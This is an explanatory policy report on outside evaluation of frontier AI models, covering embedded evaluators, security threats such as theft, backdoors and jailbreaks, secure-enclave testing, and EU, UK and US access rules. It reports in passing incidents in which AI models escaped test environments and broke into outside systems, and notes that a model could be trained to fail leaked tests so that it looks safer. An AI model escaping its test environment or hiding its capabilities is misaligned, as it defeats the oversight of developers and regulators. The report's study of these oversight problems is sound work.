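| Unannounced timing | Comes at a random date within an agreed period | Evaluators see ordinary conditions | Vetting and supervision are hard to arrange at short notice |

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment now, with closer investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where there are too few evaluators for that, they would accept periodic visits of flexible length as a stopgap. Their argument is convincing for monitoring, because a clean result in March is weak evidence about a system that staff have rebuilt by June. It is less convincing for parts of the company that change slowly. The OpenAI investigation supports flexible length. If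 it had ended after two days, as planned, the researchers would have based their published conclusions on fewer than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually saw.

### Terms agreed in advance

OpenAI provided the extra days and data voluntarily, and another developer might have refused. Charnock and colleagues therefore want a written agreement before work starts. Evaluators would get the same access as the staff who do similar risk assessments inside the company, or as senior alignment researchers. If they asked for more, the developer would have to provide it or give them a specific reason for refusing. Putting this burden on the developer matters because nobody can list in advance everything an investigation will need. However, the company can't fully predict what it will have to share, and each new request may cause delay while its security staff consider the risks.

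The agreement should also set security rules, such as requiring evaluators to use company laptops and limiting what they can take away. These rules make wide access easier to accept, but a developer that controls the evaluators' notes too tightly could influence the result.

A developer can protect evaluators legally by offering a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue them for good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Without one, evaluators may test less or soften their conclusions. The agreement should also cover what happens if a court demands the evaluators' records, and it should preserve any legal right to blow the whistle. Negotiating these terms takes time, and the developer may want to review any disclosure first, which could discourage an evaluator from making it.

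### Resident inspectors in other industries

Permanent outsiders are nothing new in dangerous or heavily regulated businesses. Charnock and colleagues compare continuous assessment with three American examples.

| Industry | Legal basis | Inspectors on site |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Federal regulation (10 C.F.R. § 50.70) | At least two resident inspectors at each plant |
| Large banks | Federal statute (12 U.S.C. § 481) | A continuous presence at the largest institutions, those with assets over $500 billion |
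| Meat | Federal statute (21 U.S.C. § 603) | No slaughter for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present |

These inspectors work under federal law, whereas an embedded evaluator at an AI company is there with the company's consent, under a contract. The meat rule is the strictest, because production has to stop if the inspector is absent. A training run can continue if METR's evaluators leave. The examples show that companies can operate with inspectors permanently in the building, but they are weaker evidence that a voluntary arrangement would have the same effect.

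Inspectors who spend years at one company may come to see things as it does, or hope for a job there. Two remedies are rotating inspectors and imposing a cooling-off period, such as the one-year ban that stops certain senior US bank examiners from taking paid work with institutions they supervised. Charnock et al. propose both for AI, along with disclosure of personal and financial ties and regular review of the findings by colleagues who don't work at the developer. A cooling-off period that also covers rival developers would help protect trade secrets.

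Each remedy has drawbacks. A new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and people with the right skills may refuse a job that limits where they can work next. Rotation also requires replacements, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this kind of evaluation.

METR spent just six days at OpenAI, yet it disclosed that the prospect of future access had influenced some of its judgement calls. While drafting its report, it knew that a critical account might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. It stood by its conclusions. Rotation would not solve this problem, because a fresh team from the same organisation would still need to be invited back, unlike nuclear inspectors, and would feel the same pressure.

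### What the companies promised and what was in place by November

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team "ongoing access", with desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk-assessment staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also pledged employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not pledge as much.

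The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already had other business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. When Anthropic opened its systems to METR staff in October, it said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR was separately investigating the incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. By early November METR had published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but it described both as external reviews, so they don't show what the embedded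 team can do.

OpenAI described its November agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, as a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and the work they would do, but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House document, which calls for less than the pledge, and did not mention the pledge.

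The reported terms support his reading. OpenAI has approved a list of employees Apollo's assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that none of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask the company for a statement about things they learn informally. It also said that assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

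That may be enough for a narrow technical question, such as whether a particular monitor works. Six weeks earlier, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had asked for much more, warning that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked the necessary access. The approved list is probably the most damaging restriction, because an employee with a concern that management doesn't want to hear is unlikely to raise it with an assessor who must first tell the company.

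## Protecting models, trade secrets and dangerous test material

Security is the easiest reason for a developer to defend when restricting evaluators' access. In February 2023 Meta shared LLaMA, a model it was still developing, with approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this leak in a study of what can go wrong when outsiders get access. A taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, produced the study with Google's support. It draws on 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluators.

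### The threats

Hurel and colleagues divide the risks into seven categories:

- model theft, in which someone copies the weights or trains an imitation on the model's answers;
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model;
- model manipulation, which means tampering with the model itself, for instance by adding a backdoor;
- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards;
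- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
- credential compromise, in which an attacker gets hold of an evaluator's password or access token;
- access persistence, in which an account still works after the evaluation has ended.

An eighth category, weaponisation, covers the harm an attacker might then do with the model, such as automating cyberattacks.

Most of the study's real-world examples did not involve evaluators. In one, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. In another, an Anthropic contractor left guidance for training work in an open folder. The LLaMA leak is the closest to a leak by evaluators, but Meta had handed out the model's weights, which evaluators often don't need. There is therefore little public evidence that evaluators leak secrets, though companies disclose few incidents.

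### One cell of the Access–Risk Matrix

The taskforce's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each of eight kinds of access would help with each threat. "High" means the access is the main way to carry out the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly. The table gives some of the ratings, with a dash where the taskforce gave none.

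| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Read its internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Change its internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| See evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

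Suppose an evaluator asks to read a model's activations and weights, and the developer wants to know how much this raises the risk of theft. In the matrix, the row for reading internals lists two things a thief could do with that access, which are copying the weights and stealing the design of the architecture. The developer rates the risk as high because theft would be much harder without the access. The thief would have to break in or build an imitation from the model's answers. The developer then consults the study's list of controls against theft, which include keeping the weights in an environment that nothing can leave, recording the evaluator's sessions, screening its staff, and requiring it by contract to destroy data afterwards.

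The high rating covers weights and activations together, but theft is much harder for an evaluator who reads only activations. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say they can change with context. A developer that ignored context could cite the high rating to refuse a fairly safe request.

The taskforce considered only private evaluators and independent researchers, not regulators or law enforcement. Its controls are designed for access under a contract or similar agreement, not a legal demand. A regulator might hold secrets from several competing companies, which would make it a more attractive target than most evaluators.

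### Dangerous knowledge in tests and results

Some of the most sensitive material belongs to the evaluator. A good test of biological risk covers the obstacles that stop real projects, and its scoring key contains the solutions. Transcripts can be even more sensitive, because a helpful-only model may have written out a full answer. Even a summary of the results can show an attacker which safeguards failed.

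Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation data as a high risk for accidental exposure but a low one for weaponisation, mentioning only that it could help attackers choose targets. The weaponisation rating seems too low for a set of biology questions with worked answers, though their controls address the problem. Evaluators would need rules for storing, sending and keeping transcripts, and would have to tell the developer about any dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours of finding it. The reporting deadline lets the developer act quickly, but may also lead it to change the model before the evaluator has finished testing.

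### What protection costs the evaluator

Under the principle of least privilege, an evaluator's account gives access only to what the agreed test requires and expires automatically. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* adds segregation of duties, dividing sensitive tasks so that no single person can do all of them. These measures limit the damage from a stolen password. However, an evaluator who finds something unexpected has to ask for more access, which reveals to the company what the evaluator is investigating.

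Company-managed laptops, which Anthropic promised its embedded evaluators, let the developer block copying and cut off access immediately. But evaluators may be unable to install their own tools, and the company may be able to read their notes. Supervised rooms protect documents better, because evaluators can read them without taking copies away. However, evaluators have to travel, and if the company later disputes their report, they need its permission to see the evidence again.

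Hurel and colleagues want evaluators vetted before they get access, with security screening for staff and a check of each organisation's security. These are reasonable demands for access to weights, but they delay the start of evaluations and favour large firms over small nonprofits. Because the field is so small, strict vetting could leave a developer with very few evaluators to choose from.

Secure remote computing lets an evaluator send analysis code to the developer's servers and get back only the results. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) described "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any process on a model without copying its weights. This allows deep tests with less risk of theft, but hackers can attack through the remote connection, and the evaluator has to trust that the results are complete and unaltered.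 Tlaie and Farrell therefore wanted to combine technical, physical and legal safeguards. They preferred on-site evaluation but considered it unfeasible, though they wrote before METR's pilot at Anthropic.

Under the taskforce's plan, developers are responsible for all the technical controls and share responsibility for most of the others with evaluators. To catch theft, the developer records sessions and looks for suspicious patterns in the queries. But those records contain the evaluator's questions, which the UK's AI Security Institute doesn't want developers to log. Ordinary computing can't meet both needs, because whoever controls the machine can usually see what runs on it.

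### Tests that keep both sides' secrets

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current practice doesn't protect developers or evaluators well enough, and that evaluators' privacy has had especially little attention. The most developed remedy is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The enclave also produces a signed certificate showing exactly which code it is running, so both sides can put their secrets in if they agree on the code beforehand.

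OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Each side prepared its real material and a fake version in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test code using only the fakes.
3. Both sides read and approved the code, and could check the enclave's certificates.
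4. The model and the questions travelled to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, but moving the material and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for the run. On either figure, computing time was not a serious obstacle, though the test was tiny. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. The researcher could see the model's architecture, and Anthropic could see the test code. Trask and colleagues also warn that in a large cluster of enclaves, the timing of messages between chips might leak information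 about the model.

The first trial with real secrets followed in 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The research institute AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the Singapore prompts were meant to draw out content that would be harmful there. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that evaluators previously had to rely on contracts and on promises not to log their prompts.

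Google's announcement is good evidence that two organisations can run a confidential test on a commercial model, but it gives no scores, so it doesn't show whether hiding the prompts changed the result. The trial also used a small model and sets of prompts, a much simpler setup than a cyber evaluation in which an agent works for hours with many tools. Both sides have to approve the code in advance, so a human tester can't easily change tactics after a surprising answer. The certificate shows which code ran, but the evaluator still needs a way to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one the company will release. Google also supplied the cloud service, so the evaluators relied heavily on the hardware to protect the test from Google.

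The same idea can work for training data. EleutherAI's *third party evals* reports a demonstration with OpenMined in which outsiders could query a private dataset without access to the sensitive data. An evaluator might use this to check whether a model was trained on the test questions. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the findings in voluntary standards.

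### Hidden tests and the sealed exam

Evaluators hide their questions to keep them out of training data. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers wrote new questions to match a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new questions, which suggests that they had partly learned the old ones.

Leaked questions can distort the result of a dangerous-capability test in either direction. A model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is. A developer could train a model to refuse or fail the leaked questions, so that it looks safer but keeps the underlying ability.

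If test questions stay secret permanently, outsiders can't check whether they are fair or whether the scoring is right. Cruz and Aji therefore propose a sealed exam, modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which the secrecy is temporary. Organisers would collect problems through an open call, choose a set and put it in an encrypted file. They would then publish the file's hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Companies would have to submit a fixed version of their model before seeing any problems. The organisers would test every model with the same software, and afterwards publish the problems and the scoring code.

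Four groups would share the work, so that none controlled the whole exam. A steering committee would set the rules and plan the release of the material, a task committee would choose and seal the problems, operators would run the tests, and a separate team would write the report. People who contributed problems would normally not be allowed to enter a model in the same round. If someone found a scoring error, the organisers would disclose it, fix it and retest every model.

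Nobody has tried this proposal yet, and Cruz and Aji designed it for general benchmarks. It works best when the organisers can run the model themselves. A company that doesn't share its weights would instead give them online access and promise not to change the model, but the organisers couldn't detect every change. Publishing the problems afterwards is also unacceptable if they contain dangerous biology. Cruz and Aji suggest delaying the release of security-sensitive tasks or removing parts of them, but then the public can't fully check the exam.

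### Reviewers who see what the public cannot

Controlled disclosure lets a few vetted people examine material that is too dangerous to publish. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would publish their evidence if they could do so safely, and otherwise show it to a confidential panel. If they could do neither, they would have to weaken their claim.

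In a hypothetical example, a paper claims, based on 2,400 test prompts, that a model remains below a danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The panel would receive the prompts, the scoring instructions and the reasoning behind the threshold. The public would get a summary of the methods and results, an explanation of what the authors withheld, and the panel's statement on whether the evidence was adequate.

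The panel would have five to seven members, drawn from national AI safety institutes and from academics without ties to the companies. They would serve for three years, withdraw from cases involving anyone they had worked with in the previous five years, and leave a record whenever they opened the material. These rules should reduce leaks and favouritism, but they shrink a pool of experts that is already small. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose starting with at most five papers per conference cycle.

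### Security as a pretext

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk, so a developer that doesn't want scrutiny could use their matrix to object to almost any request on security grounds. The matrix has no column for the harm that might follow if nobody tests the model properly. The taskforce did not intend it to be used to avoid scrutiny, and the first recommendation in RUSI's summary of the study is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

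Companies may have reasons other than security for restricting access. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that major AI companies have widely different access policies, and that some allow almost no outside access to unreleased models. Differences in security staff and systems may explain part of this variation, but companies that face similar thieves would probably have more similar policies if security were their only concern.

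A developer's security objection is more credible when it names a specific threat and offers a safer way to answer the evaluator's question. A developer worried about theft of its weights can run the evaluator's code on its own servers, and one worried about a leaked document can let the evaluator read it in a supervised room. A developer that rejects every such alternative probably has another reason for refusing, though for some live tests with many tools a safe alternative may not exist yet.

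Vishwarupe and colleagues propose rules that would give authors less to gain by withholding evidence. Authors who let nobody check their evidence, even in confidence, could still describe their experience, but they could not use it to claim that a model was below a danger threshold or ready for release. This seems fair even when the security concern is genuine, because readers have no more evidence than they would if it were an excuse. But the rules would bind only authors seeking to publish at the conference, so a company could still make the same claim in a launch announcement.

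## What governments can demand and what they are given voluntarily

When a developer refuses access to an outside evaluator, for security or other reasons, the evaluator usually has to accept it. A regulator can require access if the law covers both the model and what the regulator wants to see. The table compares the main arrangements, of which only the EU's AI Act now places a legal duty on developers. The FRONTIER Act is a bill in the US Congress, and its row is based on the July 2026 text.

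| Arrangement | Who may ask | For what | When | If the developer refuses | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Documents, and access to the model | Since August 2026, when it has grounds to investigate | Fines of up to 3% of yearly turnover | The Commission and any experts it appoints |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody; the developer must find evaluators itself | Outside tests for large-scale risks | Before release | The developer has to show in another way that it obeys the Act | The AI Office |
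| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Whatever the developer agrees to | Mostly before release | No penalty | The institute and the developer; the public sees what the institute publishes |
| US agreements with CAISI | CAISI | Models, often with safeguards reduced | Before and after release | No penalty | Mainly the government and the developer |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; the developer may offer | Access to models above a classified cyber threshold | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | No penalty | The government, which shares assessments "as appropriate" |
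| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A licensed assessor that the developer hires | Records, staff and systems | At least every six months | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The Commerce Department and the developer; the public gets a redacted copy |

### The EU's power to ask and to test

The AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for supervising developers of general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that developers must keep about their models and any other information it needs to check that they are complying.

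Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test a model directly. The office can begin an evaluation when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office, can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can request access through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or other technical means, including source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing (Blue Note Logic, *Power to conduct evaluations*).

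The fines go up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also tell a company to reduce a risk, restrict its model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

Article 92 doesn't specify how deep the access may go. An API alone could mean black-box testing, but "technical means" could also include activations or a version of the model without safeguards. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect model weights and their hosting infrastructure. That would be deeper access than any outside evaluator is known to have had to a closed commercial model. However, Article 92 gives the Commission a power to investigate without setting up routine testing, and developers don't have to wait for the AI Office before releasing a model.

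### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and simulate attacks on them, but it doesn't require them to involve outsiders. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models for systemic risks.

A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has gone through a full risk assessment. It is also excused if it looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

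Both exceptions have a sensible purpose, since not every small update needs a full outside test and qualified evaluators are scarce. But both depend heavily on the developer, which judges whether the new model is as safe as the old one before any outsider has looked. The developer also sets the terms it offers evaluators, and a company that offers one week and strict confidentiality may well find that nobody suitable applies.

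The AI Office would make its own judgement in a dispute over whether an evaluator's access was "appropriate". It can learn what happened from outside evaluators' reports, which signatories must share as far as confidentiality allows. Signatories that used no outside evaluators must explain why.

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, while Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and may have to answer more questions about how it does so.

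### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said that the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on the market. The companies replied, and in early November the AI Office was still analysing the answers.

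On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments, asking how many there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learnt of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

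A legal right to information is less useful when the regulator doesn't know what to ask for and the company doesn't know what it has. An evaluator who reads incident logs inside the company is more likely to find the right questions. The AI Office could appoint experts to do something similar under Article 92, but it has not done so with OpenAI or Anthropic. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, says formal proceedings might open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

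If the case goes further, the companies may argue that the AI Act doesn't apply. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Hugging Face attack began during an internal test. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said that they do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* adds that the exemption doesn't cover tests under real-world conditions, which might help the Commission.

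If the lawyers are right, the Commission could examine every model that OpenAI sells in Europe and still have no right to examine the unreleased prototype behind the attack. The official's reading would let the Commission examine the prototype, but only after it had done damage.

### What the UK and US evaluators get by asking

The UK has no law like Article 92. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department and cannot compel developers to do anything, so it negotiates access to each model. It has gained extensive access this way, including to several versions of Anthropic's Mythos and a pre-release Astra with its cyber filters switched off. A developer would face no penalty for refusing, and it can decide whether to release its model whatever the institute finds.

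The institute has little power over the terms of its access. For example, it can ask developers not to log its test questions but cannot require it. Like METR, it also has to keep developers willing to work with it again, although its public funding makes it less dependent on them than a nonprofit that sells its services would be.

The American arrangement is much the same. The Next Web describes CAISI's agreements with five developers as commitments that a company can drop at any time. CAISI cannot subpoena documents or delay a release, and no statute requires a company to submit a model. A company that found a dangerous capability in its own tests could legally decline to show CAISI the model and release it anyway.

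CAISI has fewer than 200 staff. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes its $15 million budget as too small for systematic testing. CAISI is also exposed to politics. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict. People who know how to test frontier models have often worked for a company that makes them, so a government that distrusts one of those companies loses some of the talent it needs.

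Little is public about what CAISI's evaluations have achieved, and The Next Web could only presume that the results had informed policy. It is not publicly known whether any company has changed a model because of CAISI's findings, which makes the programme hard to judge from outside.

### Executive Order 14409 and its 30-day window

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave this kind of testing a more formal shape for one type of risk. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers cyber capabilities only, and works as follows:

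1. Government agencies develop a classified process for measuring how capable a model is at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
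4. The two sides work together to choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order's 30-day window comes before the release to trusted partners, which may happen well before public release. Press reports often describe the window as a month before public release, as the Associated Press does in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The government can therefore start earlier than those reports suggest, when a finding can still change who gets access.

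The government may not have long, because 30 days is a maximum and a developer could offer three. Even the full period is only slightly longer than the EU Code's 20 business days. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump refused to sign a version of the order in May because he feared it would weaken America's lead over China.

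Classifying the threshold has an obvious justification, since a public one could show attackers which capabilities the government fears most, but it also makes the NSA director's decisions very hard to check. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent", because the government could use it against companies it was in conflict with. The public may not see the terms of cooperation either. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for designing the voluntary framework, but the order doesn't require the agencies to publish it.

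Under Section 3(c), this part of the order cannot be read as authority to require a licence or approval before release. A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule, but it may still face consequences. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order is voluntary in form but builds institutions that could have mandatory implications. The government also soon showed that it had other ways to stop a model.

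Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used its export-control powers against Anthropic's Fable 5, in effect suspending access to the model worldwide. Sexton says this didn't follow from a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a way around Fable's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Although the episode didn't involve a refusal to cooperate, it gives developers a practical reason to stay on good terms with the government.

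### Audits that don't test the model

American states' AI laws mostly deal with what companies promise and report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, so the state will mostly see what companies write about themselves. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

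SB 315, an Illinois law, requires an independent audit every year. IAPP's *A View from DC* calls this the main difference from similar laws in California and New York.

An audit of compliance is different from a dangerous-capability evaluation. Suppose a company's framework promises that staff will test each new model on a set of biology problems and delay the release if it scores above 60%. An auditor can check that the staff ran the test, recorded the score and followed the rule. If the staff used poor prompts and the model scored 40% when it could have scored 70%, the company passes the audit and releases a dangerous model. An outside evaluator might discover the real score but would not necessarily learn that, six months earlier, managers had ignored the rule for another model. (The numbers are invented.)

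Auditors and evaluators also need different kinds of access. Auditors mostly need records and interviews, while evaluators need the model itself, preferably without its safeguards. A law that gives auditors every document may therefore not give evaluators access to the model.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require companies that build models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to undergo two outside examinations, an audit and a broader review.

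| | Compliance audit | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Question | Has the company followed its own safety framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Who does it | A third party with proven expertise | An organisation with a licence from the Commerce Department |
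| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Access | Records, staff and systems, as far as reasonably necessary | The same, in unredacted form and on request |
| Security limits | The developer may restrict note-taking and copying or require review on site | Restrictions must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" |

The assessor would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold it back. The developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor what it would fix, and the assessor would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. A new under secretary at the department could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident. Refusing access would cost up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

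The assessor would also have to describe in the report any significant limit on its access. This rule is useful and adds little work. A developer could still cite security as a reason to withhold something, but the government would know that it had done so.

The bill does not clearly require anyone other than the developer to test a model's dangerous capabilities. An organisation applying for a licence must submit the benchmarks and methods it would use, and its access to "systems" could well include models, so it could run such tests. The regulations might require it to. But its task is to judge whether the developer manages risk adequately, and it might rely on the developer's own results. The developer's framework must also explain how the developer uses a third party to assess whether a model will cross its danger thresholds. This is the closest the bill comes to requiring an outside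 test, but it gives that third party no access rights of its own.

King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, sees this openness as a strength. Detailed technical standards written into the law would soon be out of date, whereas licensed assessors can change their methods as models change. But this leaves a great deal to the assessors' judgement. The bill counts risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether they do.

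The bill is stronger than the EU's arrangement on internal use. The assessor's duties explicitly extend to risks from models that a company uses only internally. An assessor that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

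Sexton's main criticism is that nobody has to decide, before a release, whether the model should go out. With a report only every six months, a company could release a model and replace it with another between two reports. The system would also start slowly. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, the largest developers would have a year from the first licence to hire an assessor, and the first report could take another six months, which would put that report two years or more after the bill became law.

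At the end of 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* still listed the bill as pending in a House committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan began to rework it after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and that she was prepared to proceed without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models. By the end of November she had released a summary but no full text. The July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so any version would then have to be introduced in the next Congress.

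The biggest change concerns state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, and it was aimed at laws such as those in Illinois and New York. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that Trahan's new summary would let stricter state laws survive. Technology companies want a single national standard because conflicting state rules are costly to follow. AVERI, the research institute that took part in the test of Google's model with hidden prompts, called the July bill the strongest federal proposal to date in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But it wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. That seems right, because with the two-year delay Illinois could otherwise lose its yearly audit long before the federal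 assessments began.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems slowed or shut down after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill would therefore probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which its sponsors had in mind, for much the same reason that lawyers doubt the AI Act's reach.

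### Should testing be mandatory?

Sexton argues for mandatory vetting, with an independent evaluation before each new frontier model is released and the power to block any model that fails. Under a voluntary system, a company can withdraw at any time, and it has the most reason to do so when it has just found something alarming in its own model. The US doesn't let makers of cars, medicines or nuclear equipment choose whether to submit to checks.

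Sexton also argues that developers are not free from government control even without mandatory vetting. The Fable 5 order showed that the government can already block a model without a published standard. It issued no such order for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similar in capability. A company that knew which tests it had to pass could plan for them, and the public would have some reason to believe that a cleared model was safe.

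Sexton acknowledges that giving one agency power over releases has drawbacks. Developers release models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make a decision. A president could also use the agency's power for reasons unrelated to safety. Licensed private assessors might be quicker and less political, but they could become too friendly with the companies that pay them and would find it harder to get classified information.

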